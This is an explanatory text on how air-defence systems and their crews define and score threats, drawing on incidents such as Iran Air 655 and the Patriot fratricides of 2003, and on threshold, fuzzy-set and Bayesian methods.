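A crossing object may even vanish from the radar. Hills and buildings return a strong signal with no Doppler shift, so designers often program radars to discard anything that is barely closing or receding. If the cut-off is 20 metres per second, the aircraft disappears for about six seconds around its nearest point. Under the ship's definition of "fast-moving", the system keeps the last label for only two seconds without data before it sends the case to the operator, who would see an aircraft that the radar had just lost. The car would not appear at all because it never reaches the cut-off.

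### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed an F-14 fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's equipment had recorded the aircraft climbing.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), and the defence secretary approved its findings with some changes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared those findings with what Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first announced.

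| | First announcement | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet | 10,000 feet |
| Vertical movement | Diving | Climbing |
| Route | Outside its usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The speed error was fairly small, and a fighter can fly at either 450 or 500 miles per hour. Mistaking the climb for a dive mattered more, because a climbing aircraft looks much less like an attacker. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the misread data led the captain, Will Rogers, to judge the aircraft a threat. It was 9 miles away when the missiles destroyed it.

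The crew had come to expect a fighter, according to another article from the U.S. Naval Institute. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the airfield from which the airliner took off. Another American cruiser had warned away an F-14 the day before, and intelligence had predicted an unusual attack around the Fourth of July. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats during the seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch.

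A mistake with the identification equipment then seemed to confirm the expectation. The crew member who queried the airliner's transponder used the console's controls wrongly and received a reply from an Iranian military aircraft on the runway at Bandar Abbas. The reply was in a code that F-14s were known to use, and the crew attributed it to the airliner. This convinced the ship's tactical information coordinator that an F-14 was attacking. The inquiry found that he then distorted the flow of data in an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario", which it called "scenario fulfillment".

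The inquiry also concluded that Rogers, the ship's captain, had acted prudently on the information he used, and that Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly low near a battle. The later US definition of "imminent" depends on the facts "known to US forces". His case would be hard to classify under that definition, because the ship's system held the correct altitude but he acted on a mistaken report that the aircraft was descending.

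### The strobes that the bomber could not detect

On the evening of June 9, 2014, an American B-1 bomber was supporting US and Afghan troops under fire near Arghandab, in southern Afghanistan. Some soldiers climbed a ridge to reach the attackers. Word of the move did not properly reach the ground commander or the joint terminal attack controller, the airman who directed air strikes from the ground. The bomber's crew then reported muzzle flashes on the ridge.

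The controller told the crew that infrared strobes, which are invisible to the naked eye, marked friendly troops, and that positions without them were hostile. He asked whether the crew could see any markers there, and they answered, "Negative IR strobes" (Military Times, 2014). The bomber dropped two 500-pound bombs, killing five American soldiers and one Afghan. Stars and Stripes' *Deaths were avoidable in Afghan 'friendly fire' incident* explains that the flashes had come from the soldiers' own weapons.

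The crew had searched with the aircraft's Sniper targeting pod, which cannot detect infrared strobes, but everyone involved in the decision, on the ground and in the air, believed it could. The pilots' night-vision goggles could detect the strobes, but only within 7,000 metres, according to Air Force Times (2014). The official investigation, U.S. Central Command's *Friendly Fire Airstrike in the Vicinity of Arghandab, Afghanistan*, calls the crew's answer a "false negative".

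In the terms used earlier for hostile intent, "no strobes in the pod" had no value as an indicator. It would appear in 100% of friendly positions and 100% of hostile ones, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate, but the controller took it as close to proof. The crew's answer was accurate, because they had looked and seen no strobes. However, the controller needed to know whether they would have seen strobes if any had been there.

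*Actively Building Context (ABC)* (Norberg, Gluck and Seale, 2023), a study for the Air Force Research Laboratory, lists several failures: inaccurate information about troop positions, radio messages blocked by mountains, a contradiction that the pilots did not question, and the misunderstanding about what they could see. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the investigating general concluded that the deaths could have been avoided if the team had understood its equipment, followed standard tactics and communicated well. *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018) covers a later argument, prompted by a television programme, over whether the pod was the real cause. The two explanations are compatible, because the pod had a serious limitation for this task and the team did not know about it.

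### What a definition can repair

The bomber's sensor could not detect what mattered. On the *Vincennes* the sensor worked, but display, attention and expectation all contributed to an error in how its data reached the captain and were understood.

A definition can help most with problems of sensing. For the bomber, "unmarked position" could have meant that an instrument able to detect a strobe at that distance had searched the spot and found none. Any other result would count as "cannot tell". The pod would then have given the controller no grounds for calling the ridge hostile. Whoever writes the definition must know the pod's limits, but can look them up in a manual without time pressure. The crew would still have needed another way to identify the soldiers, because the pod could not detect strobes. A Doppler reading near the moment of crossing would also count as "cannot tell".

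"Descending" is hardly a vague word. The crew of the *Vincennes* knew what it meant, and the ship had the numbers needed to apply it, so a better definition would not have helped them. A definition can, however, change who applies the word. If a screen shows only the latest altitude, an operator has to remember the previous figure to tell a climb from a dive. Software can compare the last five readings and put "climbing" beside the track. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon announced changes to the displays after the inquiry.

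The research on acceleration also supports showing people whether a vehicle is accelerating rather than training them to estimate it. In *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration*, people who learned the result after every attempt still did not allow for a vehicle's acceleration properly. In the experiment with the acceleration signal, a band of light around the windscreen showed whether the vehicle was speeding up, and this changed how people judged it. So a definition should use instrument readings for speed, distance and arrival time where possible, and rely on the operator for what the instruments miss.

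Problems of attention are harder to fix with better definitions. Wray and colleagues point out that software often handles a complicated picture better than people do, while people are better at picking out what matters in it. A system can use a definition to trigger an alarm when a track changes from climbing to descending, but an operator in a gun battle may not notice the alarm, and each extra alarm makes the others easier to miss.

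Expectation is a harder problem still, because an operator who is sure of an attack can dismiss a contrary reading as an instrument fault, and will sometimes be right. According to the Naval Institute article, British Spitfire pilots shot down British Hurricanes near the English coast in 1939 after false radar returns had turned three expected aircraft into 30. The radar was wrong, and so were the pilots, who saw the German fighters they were expecting. Always trusting the instrument might have saved Flight 655, but it would not have helped the Hurricanes. When an operator's report contradicts a sensor, the definition can treat the disputed fact as unknown until somebody else has checked the raw readings. For a climb or a dive, that person would compare two altitudes taken a few seconds apart.

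## Fixed thresholds: definitions built into air-defence systems

Armed forces have used machines with built-in definitions of "threat" for decades. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, traces automatic air defence back to the Second World War and counts at least 89 countries that own such systems. Most of these systems recognise a threat by its trajectory and velocity, using limits that designers have set on those two measurements in place of the word "hostile".

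### The Phalanx gun's three tests

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US warships carry as a last defence against missiles. According to SIPRI, its control system checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed lies within a preset band. If $r$ is the distance to the object, $d_{\text{CPA}}$ its predicted closest approach and $v$ its speed, the three tests are roughly

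$$\frac{dr}{dt} < 0, \qquad d_{\text{CPA}} \le D, \qquad v_{\min} \le v \le v_{\max},$$

where $D$ is how near the path must come to count as a hit.

With an invented $D$ of 100 metres and a speed band of 100 to 1,000 metres per second, only the cruise missile counts as a threat among the four tracks used earlier to compare measures of speed. The airliner's closing speed is within the band, but its path stays 15 kilometres away. The speedboat and the trawler are heading straight for the ship but are too slow. "Threat" here means something close to "missile about to hit us", and the machine doesn't have to infer anyone's intention.

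Public descriptions of the path test differ. In some, the object only has to be able to turn and hit the ship. That version covers many more objects, because an aircraft 25 kilometres away can usually still turn towards the ship.

Designers chose the three tests, but the crew can adjust the speed limits by hand. The ship's commander decides whether to activate the gun and in which mode. In automatic mode the gun fires by itself, and in manual mode it recommends firing and an operator gives the command. The crew cannot add a test to identify whose aircraft is approaching, and SIPRI notes that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft is uncommon on such guns. A friendly jet flying low and straight at the ship could therefore pass all three tests.

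The automatic mode exists because there is so little time to respond. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes a sequence in which the system detects a missile by radar at 10 miles, locks on at 5 and opens fire at about 2. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the 10 miles in 54 seconds and the last 2 miles in 11 seconds.

Manual mode doesn't remove the risk. In 1996, the Phalanx gun on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 after locking onto the aircraft instead of the practice target it was towing. A review board concluded that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer gave the firing order too early.

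### Rules that an Aegis commander sets

Aegis, the combat system on many US cruisers and destroyers, gives the ship's commander more control over the definitions. The commander sets "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules. The "if" part lists conditions on a track, and the "then" part gives the system's response, which can range from alerting the crew to launching a missile. The US Navy keeps the working values secret, but an invented statement shows the form:

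> If a track has not identified itself as friendly, is closing at more than 250 metres per second, is below 100 metres and is within 30 kilometres, then recommend a missile launch.

A track must meet every condition, so the commander can narrow the rule by adding one. Near a busy air route, for example, the commander might limit the rule to airspace that airliners don't use. The commander can also switch the response between "recommend" and "launch" without changing the definition.

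SIPRI reports that Aegis ships reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Former US deputy secretary of defense Work (2021) writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that such modes date from the 1980s and are meant for raids that would overwhelm human operators. He adds that Aegis can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the area.

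Sanders (2009), a US Navy officer, went further in the thesis *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, proposing software that would check and enforce the rules of engagement themselves. People would only be able to override it. Somebody would first have to turn every phrase in those rules into conditions like the ones above.

### A Tornado that met the criteria for a missile

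In the early hours of March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator. The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its computer had classified the Tornado, which was descending towards the aircraft's base, as an anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so the crew believed their battery was the target.

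The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a board of inquiry, which identified eight contributory factors. One was the Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were "very broad" because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as soon as the aircraft began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

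The Patriot's computer had applied its definition correctly. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for controls on weapons, calls the conditions under which a system applies force its "target profile", and distinguishes this from what people intend to hit. A landmine that explodes under more than 10 kilograms has a simple profile that both a soldier and a child fit. The Patriot's profile was far more complex, but it had the same fault, since it included aircraft that nobody meant to shoot down.

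The criteria also included the lack of an identification signal. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any radio query during the mission. The battery could send the encrypted query, Mode 4, but didn't have the codes for Mode 1, a simpler query that all coalition aircraft could answer.

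SIPRI notes that IFF can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. If there is no reply, the cause might be an enemy missile, a broken transponder or a battery without the right codes. Missiles never reply, so silence is some evidence of a missile, but that evidence is weaker the more often friendly transponders fail. A definition that treats silence as "not friendly" ignores the chance that the aircraft is friendly and the IFF check failed.

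The crew then relied on the label. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and covered little about Iraqi weapons or recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the aircraft's path changed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, which presumably includes more than the crew's decision.

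They also had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it concluded that the transponder's failure led the system to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew had acted within procedures and the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves as a contributory factor. The rules allowed self-defence against an anti-radiation missile, and the computer's criteria determined what counted as one, so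 any error in the criteria became an error in the rules.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's record in the same war. Its public summary criticises Mode 4 identification, which had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the weak exchange of data between air-defence systems. The board also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. The summary doesn't repeat the British criticism of the criteria.

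Automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack, but Patriot crews engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

The panel estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft. If there were two million, and the software misclassified only one in a million, it would still produce two wrong labels. A test with 10,000 simulated friendly aircraft would have only a 1% chance of revealing such an error.

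Days after the first Patriot accident, a second destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire at once. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile and found the F-18.

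The officer took "ready" to mean "prepared to fire", but with those settings it amounted to permission to fire. Better criteria for "ballistic missile" might have rejected the false track, but they would not have corrected his misunderstanding of the order.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added checks before firing. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the test script.

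### Measurement error near a threshold

A well-chosen threshold still produces wrong labels for objects close to it, because no sensor is exact. Suppose a system labels a track "fast" at 200 metres per second or more, and its readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 metres per second. About two-thirds of readings then fall within 10 metres per second of the true speed. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that one reading puts a track with true speed $v$ at or over the threshold $\theta$ is

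$$P(\text{fast}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\theta - v}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. A track truly at 195 metres per second is half a standard deviation below the threshold, so the system labels it "fast" about 31% of the time.

An operator and a machine may also use separate sensors. The last column of the table gives the chance that their labels differ in that case, assuming the sensors are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

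| True speed | Chance of the label "fast" | Chance that two sensors disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 180 m/s | 2% | 4% |
| 190 m/s | 16% | 27% |
| 195 m/s | 31% | 43% |
| 200 m/s | 50% | 50% |
| 205 m/s | 69% | 43% |
| 220 m/s | 98% | 4% |

Two partners with the same definition and equally good instruments would disagree about the 195 track almost half the time. They could address this by sharing one sensor or combining their readings before applying the threshold, but discussing the meaning of "fast" would not help.

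With one independent reading per second, the label on the 195 track would also switch between "fast" and "not fast" about 25 times a minute. Engineers prevent this by setting separate thresholds for entering and leaving the category, which is called hysteresis. A thermostat works the same way, switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

If a track is labelled "fast" at 210 metres per second and loses the label only below 190, the number of switches falls to between six and seven a minute. With thresholds of 220 and 180, the label changes about once every 90 seconds. But the wider gap delays some correct labels. A track with a true speed of 205 would take 15 seconds on average to produce a reading of 220 or more, and would travel 3 kilometres in that time.

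Hysteresis can also confuse the operator. An aircraft that has slowed from 230 to 195 keeps the label, while one that has accelerated from 170 to 195 usually doesn't have it yet. The display should show when the machine applied the label, or the machine will seem to be using two definitions.

The rule for when a target stops counting as a threat can matter as much as the rule for when it starts. During an exercise in October 1989, a Phalanx gun on the USS *El Paso* hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another American ship and killed an officer.

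### Choosing the line by the cost of errors

Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but more misses, so the best setting depends on how harmful each error is and how often it can occur. In an invented example, speed readings average 160 metres per second for harmless aircraft and 240 for attackers. Both sets of readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, which includes real differences between aircraft as well as measurement error.

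Let there be $n$ harmless aircraft for every attacker, and let $F$ and $M$ again be the harm from a false alarm and from a miss. Raising the threshold slightly prevents a few false alarms and adds a few misses. At the best threshold, the harm prevented equals the harm added:

$$n\,f_0(\theta)\,F = f_1(\theta)\,M,$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the heights of the harmless and hostile curves. For these two curves, the solution is

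$$\theta = 200 + 5\ln\left(\frac{nF}{M}\right).$$

The first row of the table describes a heavy attack with equal numbers of attackers and harmless aircraft. The other rows use 4,000 harmless aircraft per attacker, roughly the ratio in Iraq.

| Harmless aircraft per attacker | Harm of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best threshold | Attackers missed | False alarms per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
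| 1 | Equal | 200 m/s | 2% | 0.02 |
| 4,000 | Equal | 241 m/s | 53% | 0.09 |
| 4,000 | 100 times | 218 m/s | 14% | 7 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 times | 200 m/s | 2% | 91 |

A threshold chosen for the heavy attack would cause 91 false alarms per attacker if nobody changed it before a war like the one in Iraq. Raising it to 241 would nearly eliminate the false alarms but let through more than half the attackers. None of these thresholds is satisfactory, because attackers and harmless aircraft fly at overlapping speeds and harmless aircraft are far more common. The system needs another measurement to tell them apart, such as a working identification signal or a known flight route.

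Intelligence officers can estimate $n$, but a commander should set and record the ratio of $M$ to $F$, because it is a judgement about lives and risks. As with hostile intent, issuing an alert requires less evidence than launching a missile, so the two responses need separate thresholds.

### Arguments over fixed lines

One argument for fixed thresholds is that some attacks leave no time for anything else. Some armoured vehicles carry systems that shoot down incoming anti-tank missiles. According to a report cited by SIPRI, a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away. No operator would have time to decide whether such an attack was "imminent". Although Hawley criticises the Patriot, he also accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass ballistic missile attack.

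Keeping the machine inactive can also be dangerous. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, whose crew expected no attack and had left the Phalanx on standby. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died.

Fixed thresholds are predictable too. Engineers can replay a recorded track and get the same label every time, and a commander can learn beforehand what the definition will cover. This matters even to critics of autonomous weapons such as Article 36, which wants to ban systems that change their own conditions for using force or whose conditions people cannot effectively understand. A short list of fixed limits avoids both problems. Investigators could also trace the Tornado's label to its criteria, which is much harder with an operator's hunch.

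People can test a definition only on the cases they think of, and they may not act on the results. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that Mode 4's poor performance in exercises had never led to a robust fix.

Critics object that a fixed limit leaves out context. A descending fighter and an incoming missile can have similar profiles, and only the surrounding facts distinguish them. Designers can respond by adding context as further conditions. Crews already load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into air-defence systems to create zones where it is safe to fire. This works when the battery receives the information, but the one that shot down the Tornado lacked the equipment to receive much of it.

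Narrower criteria can miss real threats. If programmers had limited the Patriot's definition to weapons that Iraq was known to own, the system might have missed one that Iraq had bought secretly. For a battery surrounded by friendly aircraft, the British board's recommendation still seems right, because it would have excluded many friendly flight profiles, and the threat it risked missing was less likely.

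An adversary can also learn a fixed threshold and avoid meeting it. The Phalanx does not engage objects below its minimum speed, so a slow enough weapon can avoid the automatic response. Many attack drones are slow because they have propellers. Some cruise at about 50 metres per second, much like a light civilian aircraft, and a small quadcopter can hover. Lowering the minimum speed to include these drones would also include many harmless aircraft. Watts and Bode describe a Phalanx upgrade, first installed in 1999, that improved its defence against slow aircraft and small boats and added stations where operators could identify targets by eye, giving people more of the judgement when speed is least informative.

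The US guidance of December 2025 closes this gap because it treats drone surveillance of designated military sites as a threat regardless of the drone's speed. But software would need a measurable substitute for "surveillance", such as a boundary around the site, and a hostile operator could keep the drone just outside that boundary and use a longer lens.

Armed forces can make their limits harder to exploit by keeping them secret and changing them often, but friendly pilots cannot avoid matching criteria they don't know about. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for returning to its base, and the British board found that the aircraft might have taken a different route if the planners had allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

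Human operators are supposed to catch the remaining errors. *Meaning-less Human Control*, the report that accompanies Watts and Bode's catalogue, argues that decades of air-defence practice have made a reduced role for operators seem normal and appropriate. Hawley's experience partly supports this criticism. He considers an automated system with an inadequately trained crew to be in effect fully automated, because operators who have learned only to trust a label cannot tell when to reject it. Longer training would help, but he doubts that people can stay alert through hours of routine and then judge correctly within a minute.

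## Graded definitions: degrees of threat instead of a line

A threshold of 200 metres per second for "fast-moving" gives opposite labels to aircraft flying at 199 and 201, and the same label to aircraft flying at 201 and 400. A graded definition instead gives each aircraft a number that rises as the word fits better or the evidence gets stronger. Designers usually produce this number by adding up weighted cues from experts, by drawing a curve for each word that shows how well it fits each value (a fuzzy set), or by calculating a probability with a Bayesian network.

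Any of these methods can put "0.7" beside a track, but the number has a different meaning in each.

| Method | What 0.7 means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cues | The track scores 0.7 on a scale built from experts' judgements | Experts rate the same track very differently |
| Fuzzy set | The word applies to a degree of 0.7 | People who use the word would put the case elsewhere on the curve |
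| Bayesian network | Given the evidence and the assumptions, a statement such as "this aircraft will attack" has a 70% chance of being true | Far more or far fewer than 70% of such aircraft attack |

An operator who mistakes a fuzzy membership score of 0.7 for a 70% chance of attack might fire at an aircraft that is only fairly fast and fairly close.

### Which cues Navy officers use

After the *Stark* and *Vincennes* disasters, the US Navy paid for research into how crews judge aircraft. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises a series of these studies. The participants averaged three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles on Aegis ships. The researchers recorded which cues participants used to judge an aircraft's threat, and gave the most weight to those they used often and early.

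The studies identified 18 cues, but participants typically used only 6 to 13 of them. The six with the most weight were, in order, the country the aircraft had probably come from, its reply to an identification query, intelligence reports, altitude, nearness to a known air route, and radar emissions. Speed and distance were among the 18 but not the top six. These weights describe officers' habits and don't measure how well each cue separates attackers from airliners, so a cue could have a high weight just because it is easy to read on the console.

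Participants seemed to first guess the type of aircraft, such as an airliner, and then compare the data with what they expected of that type. The worse the fit, the higher they rated the threat. Some cues affected the rating out of proportion to their size. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 to the rating, while 500 knots added 1.8, nine times as much.

However, officers who checked more cues did not give higher ratings, and a single surprising value in one of the top six could change the result, so the ratings were not simple sums. The researchers found no sign that participants gave up their first guess when the data contradicted it. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, participants explained the data in a way that fit their guess. The crew of the *Vincennes* made the same mistake in an extreme form.

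The researchers turned these findings into an algorithm that rates aircraft from 1 to 7. It checks the top six cues first and continues only if one of them is unexpected. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with those of 17 experienced officers, so it accounted for about half of the variation in the officers' ratings. The reported p-value of 0.022 suggests that the comparison used only about ten data points.

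Matching the officers' ratings is useful because the machine will seldom surprise its operator, but it doesn't show that the ratings are right. If officers tend to misjudge a certain kind of airliner, the algorithm will misjudge it too.

### Other experts, other weights

*Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks* (Taşdemir and Atan, 2026) collected the criteria that 56 earlier studies used to score air threats. The order of these criteria is quite different from the officers'.

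| Rank | Navy officers | Criteria in 56 studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Country of origin | Distance |
| 2 | Reply to an identification query | Speed |
| 3 | Intelligence reports | Altitude |
| 4 | Altitude | Direction or dive angle |
| 5 | Nearness to an air route | Type of target |

Researchers may favour distance and speed because radar supplies them as numbers, whereas intelligence reports arrive as text. Which factors matter also depends on the task. In *Threat perception while viewing single intruder conflicts on a cockpit display*, pilots shown pictures of one nearby aircraft based their threat ratings mainly on the time left until it would be closest. The threat was a possible collision, so the other aircraft's country of origin hardly mattered.

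Taşdemir and Atan weighted each criterion by how often the studies had used it, so distance gets 13% of the total weight and intent gets 2%. They also had to estimate 73% of the values in their data table. Their neural network reproduced the resulting threat scores with a correlation of 0.96, but this doesn't show that the scores identify attackers.

Designers can also ask experts for weights directly. *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Sahni and Das, 2026) describes how an expert compares two criteria at a time and says how many times as important one is as the other. Six criteria require 15 comparisons. Suppose an expert considers altitude twice as important as speed, and speed three times as important as distance. Altitude should then be six times as important as distance, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the expert instead says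 altitude is twice as important as distance, the answers contradict each other. The method includes an index that measures the size of such contradictions, but it can't detect wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

A weighted score also needs a rule for poor information, and two designs from 2026 handle it in opposite ways. Taşdemir and Atan raise a target's threat score when data about it are missing, so that the crew doesn't overlook it. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) adds up four weighted measures for each drone and multiplies the sum by a confidence factor between 0 and 1, so a poorly tracked drone drops down the list. A drone with a sum of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.4, the same as a drone with a sum of 0.4 and a confidence of 1. The operator should respond differently to the two, perhaps by pointing another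 sensor at the first, but can't tell them apart from the score alone. A display could solve this by showing the sum and the confidence separately.

### Fuzzy sets and the rule for "and"

An ordinary set either contains an object or does not. A fuzzy set contains it to a degree, given by a membership function $\mu$, a curve that assigns each measured value a number from 0 to 1. Suppose "fast" rises in a straight line from 0 at 100 metres per second to 1 at 300, while "close" falls from 1 at 10 kilometres to 0 at 50. Between those limits, for speed $v$ in metres per second and distance $r$ in kilometres,

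$$\mu_{\text{fast}}(v) = \frac{v-100}{200}, \qquad \mu_{\text{close}}(r) = \frac{50-r}{40}.$$

A track moving at 200 metres per second, 20 kilometres away, is fast to a degree of 0.5 and close to a degree of 0.75. To score it as "fast and close", the designer must also choose how "and" combines the two numbers. Common choices are to take the smaller number or to multiply them. Some designers average them, which works more like a weighted list than like "and".

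| Track | Fast | Close | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 200 m/s at 20 km | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| B: 190 m/s at 10 km | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.725 |
| C: 300 m/s at 50 km | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Track A ranks above track B under the minimum, but below it under the product. An operator and a machine could agree on both curves and every measurement, yet send the only interceptor to different aircraft because they combine the numbers differently. The combining rule is part of the definition, and the commander should see it along with the curves.

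Each rule also has a side effect. With the minimum, track A's score stays at 0.5 as the track flies from 20 kilometres to 10, because its speed score is the lower of the two, even though most operators would feel the threat growing. With the product, the score falls as the designer adds conditions. A track that meets each of two conditions to a degree of 0.8 scores 0.64, but one that meets six conditions to the same degree scores only 0.26. Averaging gives track C a score of 0.5 although it isn't close at all.

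### An air-defence agent with 1,215 possible rules

*Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (Das, 2019) describes a simulated air-defence agent, first published in 2014, that uses fuzzy sets to rank threats from six inputs: range, velocity, altitude, angle of attack, type of target and intent. Each of the first five has three labels, such as "slow", "medium" and "fast". Intent has ten classes, including strike and reconnaissance, which the rules seem to group into five. A complete table would therefore need $3^5 \times 5 = 1{,}215$ rules.

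Experts wrote only a small set of these rules and tuned them in simulation, and the software interpolated the rest. At the extremes, a distant, slow, high-flying aircraft on reconnaissance is a low threat, and a close, fast, low-flying and very lethal one on a strike mission is a high threat.

A version with just two inputs shows how the agent gets from rules to a score. Let "fast and close" mean high threat (1), exactly one of the two mean medium (0.5), and neither mean low (0). For track A, the degrees of "not fast" and "not close" are 0.5 and 0.25. Das's agent multiplies to find how well each rule fits, which gives 0.375 for high, 0.5 for the two medium rules together and 0.125 for low. It then takes a weighted average:

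$$0.375 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.125 \times 0 = 0.625.$$

With the minimum in place of the product, the same steps give about 0.58.

The agent also has a conflict level, which a user sets between 0 (peacetime) and 1 (full-scale war). This setting changes how the agent assigns intent, so the same flight can receive a higher threat score when tensions are higher. Human crews make a similar adjustment, perhaps without noticing. Because the agent's setting is explicit, the operator can at least check which level it is using.

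The main weakness is that intent is one of the inputs. A rule such as "if the intent is strike, the threat is high" requires a person or system to have already made the hardest judgement, which is whether the intent is to strike. Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, likewise calls judgements of intent largely subjective. Das tested the agent only in simulation, where A-10 attack aircraft flew at two and a half times the speed of sound (a real A-10 is slower than sound). Users found the agent's reasoning logical, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how it would handle a real airliner.

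### Why a degree of membership is not a probability

Track A would still be fast to a degree of 0.5 even if radar measured its speed perfectly, because "fast" is a vague word. A 0.5 probability that the aircraft carries a missile is different. The aircraft either carries one or doesn't, and a clear enough view under its wings would move the probability to nearly 0 or nearly 1.

One way to connect the two is to ask a group of officers whether they would call 200 metres per second "fast". If half say yes, then 0.5 is the probability that an officer picked at random would use the word. This probability describes the officers, not the aircraft. *Air Defense Threat Evaluation using Fuzzy Bayesian Classifier* makes a related argument, that a conditional probability can describe either randomness or fuzziness, depending on the interpretation.

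Designers can easily confuse a detector's confidence in its answer with the probability that a drone is present. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes this fault in a design that combines several drone detectors. When the developers ran three detectors on background noise, all three correctly reported no drone, but the combined threat score was 0.68 because the software had counted each detector's confidence as evidence of a drone. A detector that reports no drone with 90% confidence should contribute a 10% chance of one, not 90%. The developers fixed the fault by adding a separate number for the probability of presence.

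In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) deliberately mix the two kinds of number. Their system works out how strongly the evidence supports each of eight types of aircraft, adds up the support for the types that count as high threats, and uses the total as the degree of membership in "high threat". If the evidence gives 0.8 to "missile" and 0.2 to "airliner", the membership is 0.8. That number measures how sure the system is that the object is a missile rather than an airliner, not how serious a threat the object is.

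### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, and the arrows never form a loop. Vatn's *Bayesian belief network* gives the example of diseases and symptoms. An engineer supplies the probability of each symptom for each disease, and the network calculates the probability of each disease from the observed symptoms. In air defence, the disease might be an attack, and the symptoms could be that an aircraft is heading towards the ship or doesn't answer the crew's queries.

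The arrows allow a network to account for competing explanations. Suppose 10% of unidentified aircraft are hostile, hostile aircraft never answer a query, and all the others do unless the ship's own query equipment is faulty, which happens 5% of the time. An aircraft that does not answer then has a

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 69\%$$

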